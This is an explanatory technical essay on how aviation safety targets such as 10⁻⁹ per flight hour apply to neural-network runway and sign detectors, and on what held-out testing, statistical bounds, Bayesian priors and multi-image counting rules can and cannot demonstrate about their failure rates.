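# Failure probability of learned vision systems in aircraft: what testing can show and what redundancy can add

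## Failure probability targets in aircraft and where a learned vision system fits

Aviation authorities limit how often civil aircraft systems may fail in ways that could kill the people on board. For the worst failures on large aeroplanes, the limit is about one in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers have worked to limits of this kind for decades, using hardware with measurable failure rates and software that they can trace back to written requirements. Learned components fit neither pattern. A learned component is a part of an aircraft system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules, together with the processing around it. It is usually a neural network that reads camera images. Such a network can be very accurate, but it is difficult to show that it fails rarely enough for an aircraft.

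### A camera that looks for the runway

In one possible use of a learned vision system, a camera in an aeroplane's nose takes several images a second during the approach, a few kilometres from touchdown. A neural network marks the corners of the runway in each image, and ordinary software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

This runway detector can miss a runway that is in plain view, or report it in the wrong place, for instance on a parallel taxiway, or on the runway but further to one side than the specification allows. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular on how manufacturers can comply with its main system safety rule, uses "failure" to cover both loss of function and malfunction, so both cases count. A wrong position is often more dangerous than a missed runway, because other equipment can easily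 detect a missing output, while a plausible but wrong position may go straight to the autopilot.

The detector's failure probability is the chance of either event, and it means little without a unit. One approach yields hundreds of images, and a long flight may contain only one approach, so the same detector can have very different failure probabilities per image, per approach, per flight and per flight hour.

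### From the severity of a failure to a target

A safety assessment starts from the function and leaves the technology for later. Engineers ask what would happen to the aircraft, its crew and its passengers if the function disappeared or gave a wrong result. They put each such "failure condition" into a severity class, and the class fixes the highest probability that the assessment allows, which is the safety target. For large aeroplanes the FAA gives this scale:

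| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
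| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Manufacturers do not have to prove the figure for minor failures by calculation. The other targets are stated as "about" a given value, so a calculated probability can still pass if it is up to twice the target for major failures, or up to three times the target for hazardous or catastrophic ones.

These figures are current. The FAA issued the circular on 30 August 2024 to accompany an amended rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September. The circular's severity classes and probabilities match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Sassofia (2024), a training firm that teaches the European requirements for large aeroplanes, gives the same upper limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. The American and European rules still differ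 in some ways, mostly in wording.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so flying a single aircraft could not show whether it meets the target. The FAA describes a failure this rare as one that nobody expects to happen in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type.

The 10⁻⁹ target comes from round assumptions that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The target therefore applies to a single failure condition, such as "the aircraft follows a wrong runway position to the ground", and several components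 may have to share it. The FAA also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

The row of the table that applies to the runway detector depends on how the aircraft uses its output. If the detector only draws a box on a display while the pilots land by eye on a clear day, they can look out of the window when it misses the runway, and the failure is probably minor. If the autopilot follows the detector down through fog to the runway, a wrong position could be catastrophic. The targets for these two uses differ by a factor of a million, even though the network may be the same. The calculation should normally treat any condition in which the aeroplane is meant to operate as certain, and the FAA names landings in very low visibility as one such condition, so the designer of the second system can't argue that fog is rare.

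*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the allocation for a system with a lenient target, a camera and neural network that warn the crew of a taxiing aircraft about "No Entry" signs. The pilots are already looking for the signs, so losing the warning is minor and the target is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into the failure condition, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Assuming a four-hour flight and two signs along the way, Pai halves that to 2 × 10⁻⁴, so even this minor function allows its network only about one failure in 5,000.

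A runway detector works for only a few minutes of each flight, but the FAA does not allow its risk to be averaged over the hours of cruise when it is not in use. When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the target applies per flight. The allowed probability of a catastrophic failure of the detector is therefore about 10⁻⁹ per flight. This limit stays the same on a ten-hour flight, where averaging over every hour would raise it to 10⁻⁸.

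Small aeroplanes face a looser requirement. The US rule for them, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2024), requires a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity. It contains no figures of its own, so a four-seater can be allowed a higher failure probability than an airliner. However, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the full 10⁻⁹ to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, even if they are small.

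### No single failure may be catastrophic

In addition to the numerical targets, a large aeroplane must meet the rule that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. Designers must assume that any one element can fail on any flight, regardless of its probability, and must show that the aircraft survives. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (Annighoefer, Reinhart and colleagues, 2021) notes that the European rules contain the same prohibition.

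The FAA allows only narrow exceptions, for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not happen, and it forbids using probabilities to make that case. So if a wrong output from the detector that guides an aircraft through fog could cause a crash by itself, no test score makes the design acceptable, and something else in the aircraft has to catch the error.

The rule also reflects the limits of hardware. Annighoefer and colleagues put realistic failure rates for avionics hardware at around 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times the rate allowed for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Designers meet the target through redundancy, using more than one channel for the same function.

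### Why hardware has a failure rate and software has a level

A power supply can fail because a capacitor ages or a solder joint cracks. These failures are random, so one unit may fail while an identical unit in another aircraft keeps working. Engineers can calculate a failure rate by counting failures over enough units and operating hours.

Software does not wear out. A programming mistake is present from the first flight in every aircraft that carries the code, and it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. This is called a systematic failure. Engineers learn little about such mistakes by counting flight hours, because one that has had no effect for a million hours may cause a failure on the first day an airline flies a new route. The FAA calls mistakes in requirements, design or implementation "errors", and distinguishes them from the failures they may cause.

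For conventional software the authorities therefore ask for a development assurance level, which runs from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The level sets how rigorously the developers must work. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes how engineers trace each step of the design back to requirements and test the code against them. For the most critical software, the tests must also drive every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, to each of its possible outcomes.

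Level A software therefore carries no claim that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Pai points out that the guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and apply numerical targets only to hardware. More severe consequences require a lower failure probability for hardware and a higher level for software. Annighoefer and colleagues add a practical reason for relying on process: nobody can confirm failure rates this low by observation.

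Engineers can develop the program that runs a neural network to an assurance level, like any other software. The difficulty is with the network's weights, the numbers it learns. No one can write a requirement that specifies, pixel by pixel, which images show a runway, so engineers have no requirement to trace a weight back to. Test coverage is also a poor guide, because, as Goodloe observes, testers can easily activate every neuron in a network and learn very little by doing so. That leaves testing the network on examples and counting its mistakes, which he considers at best a statistical argument.

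That kind of evidence is weaker than what is usual for aviation software, but it produces a number. Pai expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a numerical target for learned components, though the rules are still being developed.

### Training, validation and test data

An estimated failure probability is only as reliable as the images used to estimate it. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, distinguishes three sets of labelled examples. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights on the training data. Engineers use the validation data to tune the result, for example to choose between candidate networks, and the test data to measure the finished network's performance.

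A test set is "held-out" only if it was not used in either of the earlier steps. If a team tries twenty runway detectors on its test images and keeps the best, those images have become validation data. The best detector's score will be too high, because some of its lead came from luck on those particular images, so the team needs new ones for an unbiased measurement.

### How a fixed network can have a failure probability

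The networks that Agogino and colleagues consider are static, meaning they stop learning before they enter service. They are also deterministic, meaning the same image always produces the same output. A detector that misses the runway in a certain image will miss it in that image every time. All its mistakes are systematic, so it may seem odd to describe them in terms of chance.

The chance lies in which image arrives. A printed map with one wrong street is wrong in the same way for everyone who owns it, yet a driver has only some probability of being misled, which depends on how often drivers go to that street. Pai gives the idea as a formula:

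failure probability = Σ P(x) · w(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and w(x) is 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

Suppose, to keep the sum short, that the camera meets only four kinds of view and that the detector handles each kind either always correctly or always wrongly. Clear daylight makes up 90% of the images, night 8%, rain 1.8% and fresh snow on the runway 0.2%. The detector fails only on snow. Its failure probability is

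0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.018 × 0 + 0.002 × 1 = 0.002 per image.

If an airline in the far north uses the same detector, and snow fills 5% of the images there, the failure probability rises to 0.05 even though the network's weights are the same.

A network's failure probability therefore depends on the mix of inputs it receives, and a figure without a stated mix is incomplete. This is one reason developers have to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the component may be used, such as airports, weather, light and approach angles. In practice nobody can compute the sum, because there are too many possible images and neither P(x) nor w(x) is known for most of them, so engineers have to estimate it from a sample.

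The same formula works for conventional software, since a bug also causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive, although the guidelines avoid such numbers there. When developers find a mistake in conventional code, they can usually locate the faulty line and correct it. But a network trained on a finite set of images will usually get some unseen ones wrong, and its developers put it into service knowing that, so they need to know how often those images will turn up.

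### When two failures are independent

Two failures are independent if the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities. Compare two pairs of channels, each channel failing once in a thousand uses:

- Two power supplies that fail independently both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a million uses.
- Two copies of one runway detector that receive the same images both fail with probability 0.001, or once in a thousand uses.

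A second copy of the same network helps only if the computer running the first copy breaks down. It does not protect against the network's own mistakes, because both copies make the same ones. The FAA's definition of a "single failure" includes any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent. If two identical detectors both mistake the taxiway for the runway, their errors therefore count as one failure, and the rule against catastrophic single failures applies to the pair as it does to one detector.

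## What a held-out test set can prove about a failure rate

The number of images in a test sample mainly determines how much the test can prove about a runway detector. A few thousand trials can support a failure probability of one in a thousand, but supporting one in a billion takes billions of trials. Better statistical methods reduce that number only a little unless the engineers include strong prior beliefs in the calculation.

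### A test without a single failure

Suppose a detector fails with an unknown probability p on each trial, and a team runs it on n trials from a held-out test set. A trial may be an image, an approach or a flight hour, provided the team keeps to one of them. If the trials are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as later flights, the detector gets through all of them with probability

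(1 − p)ⁿ

A detector with a 1% chance of failing each trial has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row, but only a 4.9% chance of passing 300. So after 300 trials without a failure, a failure probability of 1% is hard to believe.

The 95% upper bound turns this into a number. It is the failure probability at which a run without failures would have had a chance of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

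95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the approximation works well once n is more than a few dozen. For 99% confidence, the multiplier is 4.6 instead. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same two multipliers for software in industrial safety systems.

| Failure probability to support | Failure-free trials needed (95%) | Failure-free trials needed (99%) |
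|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 30 million | about 46 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

If each trial is a flight hour, the 95% figure in the last row comes to about 342,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft. A runway detector's target is per flight, so each trial is an approach. An aircraft that flew an approach every ten minutes, day and night, would still need about 57,000 years.

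The 95% confidence level means that if a team repeated the whole test many times with fresh samples, the bound would fall below the true failure probability in at most 5% of the repetitions. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular detector's failure probability is below the bound.

### When the detector makes some mistakes

A good detector still fails occasionally, and a long test will probably include some of its failures. If the team sees k failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which k failures or fewer would have had a chance of 5%:

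Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Statisticians call the result the exact binomial bound. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a test without failures.

| Failures seen | Trials needed to support 10⁻³ (95%) | Observed failures per thousand trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 6,290 | 0.32 |
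| 5 | 10,500 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.59 |

Each tenfold reduction in the target failure rate, such as from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, requires ten times as many trials. A single failure during the test raises the required number by more than half. The right-hand column shows why a team should aim for a failure rate well below its target. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.9 per thousand trials meets a target of one per thousand, but demonstrating this would take an enormous test.

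The team also has to fix its acceptance rule before testing starts. Suppose it plans to accept the detector after 2,995 trials with no failures, but sees one failure and decides to continue to 4,742 trials, accepting the detector if there are no more failures. Either test, planned at that length from the start, would have a 5% chance of accepting a detector with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻³. A team that allows itself both chances will accept such a detector about 7.6% of the time.

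After a failure, engineers may want to repair the detector by adding images like the one it got wrong to the training data and retraining. The result is a different network with no test record, and the images they looked at no longer count as held-out. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) takes up a similar question about conventional software from work in the 1990s. It is more cautious to keep the old failure and the old successes in the count, and assume that the repair changed nothing, than to restart the count.

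### 3,488 images or nine flights

Xwing, a company that has worked on autonomous cargo aircraft, built a runway detector much like the one in the earlier examples. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reports that the detector's training set has 23,442 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones. The final test set, which a separate team keeps from the developers, has 3,488 real images from nine flights. The paper's worked example allows the detector to miss the runway on at most one approach in 10,000.

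Suppose that the detector got all 3,488 images right. Durand and colleagues don't claim this, but it is the best result the test set could give. There are two ways to turn it into a bound:

- If every image is an independent trial, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3488), or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ per image.
- If every flight is one trial, with one approach each, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or about 0.28 per approach.

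The target is per approach, and an approach in this set has nearly 390 images, so the bound per image is not as close to the target as it looks. If one wrong image were enough to make an approach fail, a failure probability of 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ per image would give 0.28 per approach, the same as before. Images from one landing also tend to be right or wrong together, so they count as fewer than 3,488 independent trials. Durand and colleagues allow for this when dividing the data by never putting images from one landing sequence in both the training set and the test set.

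A bound of 0.28 is very weak, because a detector that failed on a quarter of approaches would still have a 7.5% chance of getting through nine without a failure. To support the target of 10⁻⁴, the company would need about 30,000 approaches. Its own cargo airline was making more than 400 flights a week at the time, so it could have collected them in about a year and a half if every aircraft had carried the camera. That would be a lot of work, but feasible. At the same pace, the three billion approaches needed for a target of 10⁻⁹ would take more than 140,000 years.

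Ladkin and Littlewood also make it a condition for using the formulas that someone notices every failure, which takes work for a vision system. Xwing sent its images to outside firms, whose annotators marked the runway edges by hand, and Xwing then checked a random sample of each batch. If the check against these labels catches only half of the detector's failures, a test with no recorded failures supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

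### Bounds that need more data

Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, is a common tool in machine learning for the same job. After n independent trials, it gives a 95% upper bound of

observed failure rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 3,488 images without a failure, Hoeffding's bound is about 0.021, or 24 times the exact bound. The gap widens for smaller target failure rates because, in tests without failures, Hoeffding's bound shrinks as 1/√n and the exact bound shrinks roughly as 1/n. Supporting a bound of 10⁻³ takes 1.5 million failure-free trials with Hoeffding's inequality and 2,995 with the exact formula.

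Hoeffding's inequality is looser than the exact bound because it covers more cases. It holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, whose average varies a lot by chance. A good detector rarely fails, so its measured failure rate varies much less, and the exact bound accounts for this. When each trial is simply right or wrong, there is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality. It is useful for averages of graded scores, such as how well a predicted outline overlaps the real runway.

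Another family of bounds does without a held-out test set and works from the training data. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give the usual form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a class H satisfies

true error of h ≤ training error of h + f(H, D, δ)

where D is the training set and the term f grows with the complexity of the class. The bound has to hold for every model in the class at once because training chooses the model after seeing the data. Among a huge number of candidates, some will fit the training images by luck, and the extra term pays for that.

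The simplest version, for a finite class, shows how large the term can become. It is Hoeffding's margin with the number of possible models added:

f = √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a small network with a million 32-bit weights, the class has 2 to the power of 32 million members, and ln |H| is about 22 million. With the 23,442 real images in Xwing's training set, f is about 22. The theorem then guarantees only that the failure probability is no higher than 22, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A held-out test set is used after training has finished, so there is only one model to consider. Then |H| is 1, ln |H| is 0, and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's.

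The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension and Rademacher complexity are better measures of complexity than the number of models, but neither helps much with deep networks, which are large enough to fit almost anything. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the models can fit random labels. Kaindl and Kramer report that bounds of both kinds fail for deep learning, even though the networks often do very well on new data.

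PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution. The penalty in the bound depends on how far training has moved that distribution from one the engineers fixed before they saw the data. If training has moved it only a little, the bound can be much tighter than one based on the whole class of networks. But the bound covers the average failure rate over the random weights, and aircraft networks of the kind considered here have fixed weights, so the engineers would need a further argument to apply it to the network they install.

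Kaindl and Kramer hope that a bound of this general kind can eventually be used directly in the hazard analysis of a whole system. They wrote in 2020 that practical bounds for deep networks were only just emerging, and that one of the better ones was still orders of magnitude above the measured error. It did rank networks in roughly the right order, so such bounds may help engineers choose between candidate networks, a more modest use that they also mention. These bounds also help researchers understand why large networks work on new data. For a failure probability in a safety assessment, a held-out test is simpler and nearly always gives a smaller bound.

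Conformal prediction, another way to obtain a guarantee from data, puts a margin around each output. A team measures how far the predicted runway corners lie from the real ones in a calibration set, which the network has not trained on, and uses the largest error as the margin for later predictions. If the calibration cases and the next case were equally likely to have come in any order, the next error exceeds the margin with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. With nine calibration flights, each scored by its worst error, this gives one in ten. That is smaller than 0.28 because it is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, including lucky ones, whereas 0.28 is a bound that holds with 95% confidence. The margin is useful to the rest of the aircraft, since a wide one is a reason to distrust the position. But to get the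 risk down to 10⁻⁹, the team would need about a billion calibration cases.

### What earlier work on software found

Software engineers faced the same arithmetic long before neural networks flew. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), started from a target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. This is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester who waits for one failure should expect to wait:

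| Copies on test at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli point out that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. A single failure is also weak evidence. The tester has to wait for three failures to distinguish a system that meets the target from one that is ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. With 10,000 copies, this takes 342 years.

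They then asked whether testers could do better by learning from repairs. A reliability growth model fits a curve to a program's failure rate after each of a series of corrections, then extends the curve to predict the rate of the final version. In one experiment that they reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.00077 after the sixth. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, and at that pace a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission means 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 corrections, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

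The calculation also assumes that a curve fitted to six points holds over another eleven orders of magnitude, and there is no evidence that it does. Retraining a network on its failures gives the same kind of curve. Correcting the network for one kind of image may also make it worse on another, whereas engineers can at least inspect a change to conventional code.

Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day, if tested at ten inputs a second, would need just 1.3 years of testing for the same target. They dismiss the case because such slow systems are not usually real-time. Ashmore is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). While working at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, he built an automatic test environment for a control algorithm already in use, and it ran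 320 tests per second on each processor core. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million successful tests, which a 32-core computer can run at that speed in under eight minutes. He agrees with Butler and Finelli about software that runs continuously, because supporting the same claim for it takes 4.6 million hours.

As in Ashmore's case, a computer can test a runway detector very quickly on stored images, and at his speed three billion tests would take less than four days. However, his method also needs new inputs in the right proportions and an automatic way to check each output. Engineers can generate inputs for a control algorithm that takes a few numbers and calculate the correct outputs from its specification, but for a camera, somebody has to fly the approaches and establish where the runway was. Simulated images avoid the flying, but the result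 then depends on how well the simulator matches real cameras and weather.

Littlewood and Strigini came at the problem from the other side in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a long record without failures says about the future. Suppose that an assessor has no opinion about the failure probability before the test, and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without failure, the probability that the next m trials will also go well is

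(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so a detector that has completed 30,000 approaches without a failure has about an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without one. An airline with a large fleet might fly that many in a few weeks. To have good odds of no failure over the life of an aircraft type, the detector would first need a failure-free record of far more approaches than the type will ever fly. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone cannot demonstrate such levels of reliability, and that any case for them needs other evidence.

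### Starting from a belief about the design

How engineers built a system is also evidence about its failure rate, but a test bound does not account for it. A test with no failures gives the same 3/n bound for a carefully built detector and a hastily built one. The bound also does not account for how common bad detectors are. Suppose 100 detectors are tested, of which 10 almost never fail and 90 have a failure probability right at the bound, so that each of the 90 has a 5% chance of passing. The 10 good detectors pass along with, on average, 4.5 of the bad ones, so nearly a third of those that pass are bad.

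Bayesian inference takes this into account. An assessor first states how likely each possible failure probability is, which is the prior, and then updates it with the test results to get the posterior. Stating a whole prior is difficult. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that when a test yields few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which assessors often choose for mathematical convenience. Treating all values as equally likely is also an assumption, even though it sounds neutral.

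In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵". Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The claim to support is a looser bound, p. If the test has no failures, the worst prior has just two values. It puts all of the confidence θ exactly at ε, where the good detectors are as bad as the belief allows. The remaining 1 − θ sits immediately above p, where the bad detectors violate the claim by as little as possible and so have the best chance of passing. After n clean trials, the assessor can then be confident in the claim to at least

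θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and a RAND Corporation study had calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

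The same formula gives the following numbers for a runway detector with a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach and an engineering goal of 10⁻⁵. Without a prior, the test required about 30,000 approaches.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Failure-free approaches needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the main objection to the method. An assessor who starts out 95% sure that the detector is better than 10⁻⁵ is already at least 95% sure that it is better than 10⁻⁴, and needs no test. If the assessor starts out 90% sure, the test adds only the last five percentage points. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor's statement allows for every good detector to have a failure rate exactly equal to the goal. For a target of 10⁻⁹, with a goal of 10⁻¹⁰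 and a prior confidence of 90%, the method still requires 830 million approaches.

Relying on a prior belief can be reasonable. If the evidence from development is strong, a calculation that ignores it gives the wrong answer, and the method at least makes the assessor write the belief down so that others can challenge it. The source of the 90% matters, though. In a longer study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest starting with the record of similar systems. An assessor would estimate what fraction of systems that passed the same kind of verification later proved free of dangerous faults, then lower that figure somewhat because the records may be unreliable. They expect the strongest evidence to come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can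 verify those in the usual way.

That advice is much harder to follow for the network itself. No aircraft manufacturer has a long history of learned runway detectors to compare a new one with, and learned weights can't be traced back to requirements the way conventional code can. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes collecting partial beliefs from each stage of a network's development and combining them with operating data in the same conservative way. The plan is reasonable, but someone still has to show, for example, that a given score on a robustness test justifies 90% confidence rather than 60%. In the table above, the numbers of approaches for 90% and 50% confidence differ by more than 24,000.

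More recent work shows that the amount of testing required can depend heavily on details of the prior. Salako and Muhammad considered the claim that a piece of software will handle its next 46 demands with a probability of about 99%. If all failure probabilities are equally likely beforehand, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then kept only the amounts of probability that this prior puts below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴, and looked for the worst prior that matches all three. The requirement rose to 46,861 demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the original prior spreads probability within each range, which an assessor would probably never have thought to defend.

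With one failure in the record, the claim requires 9,229 demands under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative one. If the assessor commits to too little about how low the failure probability is, no run of successes after a single failure can support the claim. This matters for learned components because their developers expect occasional failures. Salako and Muhammad also concede that, for the very low failure probabilities aircraft need, the method works only with prior beliefs that strongly influence the result, and that finding situations that justify such beliefs needs further research.

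## From errors on single images to failures per flight

An aircraft rarely has to act on a single image. Its camera captures the same sign or runway many times in a few seconds, and the software that uses the network's output can wait until several images give the same result. A network that misses a sign in one image in ten might therefore miss only one sign in thousands. This depends on how the misses are distributed. A few misses on every sign do no harm, but if the same number are concentrated on a few signs, the aircraft misses those signs completely.

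### Six detections out of twelve

The system that warns a taxiing crew about "No Entry" signs shows how the calculation works. Pai allows the system's learned component to miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The network examines each image separately. A counting rule then confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six of 12 successive images, in any order, so the warning is lost if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

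At the assumed top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the system has about 1.2 seconds for detection. The design also assumes a pilot who reacts in three seconds, braking at 6 m/s², and detection from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. Twelve images in 1.2 seconds is about ten per second.

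If the network misses each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of losing the warning for one sign is

Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12

For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the whole sum is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The sum reaches the target when p is about 0.124, so Pai sets 0.124 as the highest tolerable miss rate per image and specifies 0.1 to leave a margin.

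The result depends heavily on how many detections the rule requires. A lower threshold works with a worse network but also produces more false warnings. The last column below assumes that the network wrongly reports a sign in 10% of images without one, again independently.

| Detections required out of 12 | Highest tolerable miss rate per image | Chance of a false warning per 12 images |
|---|---|---|
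| 5 | 0.17 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | 0.083 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Pai leaves false detections for later work and says that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

To decide how many images the test needs, he uses the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The formula then requires 26,393 independent samples. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112. At a miss rate of 0.112, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per sign, half the target. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as a less pessimistic alternative, would need about 6,800 samples.

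### The earlier braking study

Pai adapted the example from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues' *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), a case study of a system that can also brake the aircraft by itself. According to Pai, they required five detections out of 12 and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. They calculated that rate with a Poisson distribution, an approximation for counts of rare events, but acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise.

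For those two values, the binomial formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which is twice Pai's target. To meet the target with a threshold of five, the network could miss at most about 17% of images. The difference between 0.17 and 0.19 is small compared with the effect of the independence assumption, on which both figures depend.

Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missed sign as the loss of the warning function. He classes a missed sign as a malfunction, because the system can miss one while all its equipment is running normally. The crew then has no indication that anything is wrong.

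Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* describes three versions of a related runway sign classifier. The version that only announces signs to the pilot has development assurance level D, the one that can also make emergency stops has level C, and the autonomous one has level A or B.

### When the misses come together

The 12 images show the same sign in the same light, from nearly the same angle, within about a second. If snow covers half the sign in the first image, it also covers half of it in the twelfth. The network's misses are therefore unlikely to be independent.

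Suppose the network misses a particular 1% of signs in every image, perhaps because they are faded or in deep shadow. It misses the other 99% in 9.1% of images, independently, so its average miss rate is still 0.1. The counting rule works well for the ordinary signs but fails for all the difficult ones. The failure probability per sign is now about 10⁻², which is about 50 times the target and 200 times the binomial result. An image test would give this network the same score as one whose misses are all independent.

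Milder clustering also raises the probability of failure. The correlation between misses on the same sign, ρ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the network gets each sign either right in all 12 images or wrong in all 12. In the table below, the average miss rate stays at 0.1, but the rate varies from sign to sign according to a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

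| Correlation ρ | Failure probability per sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | just under |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 times |
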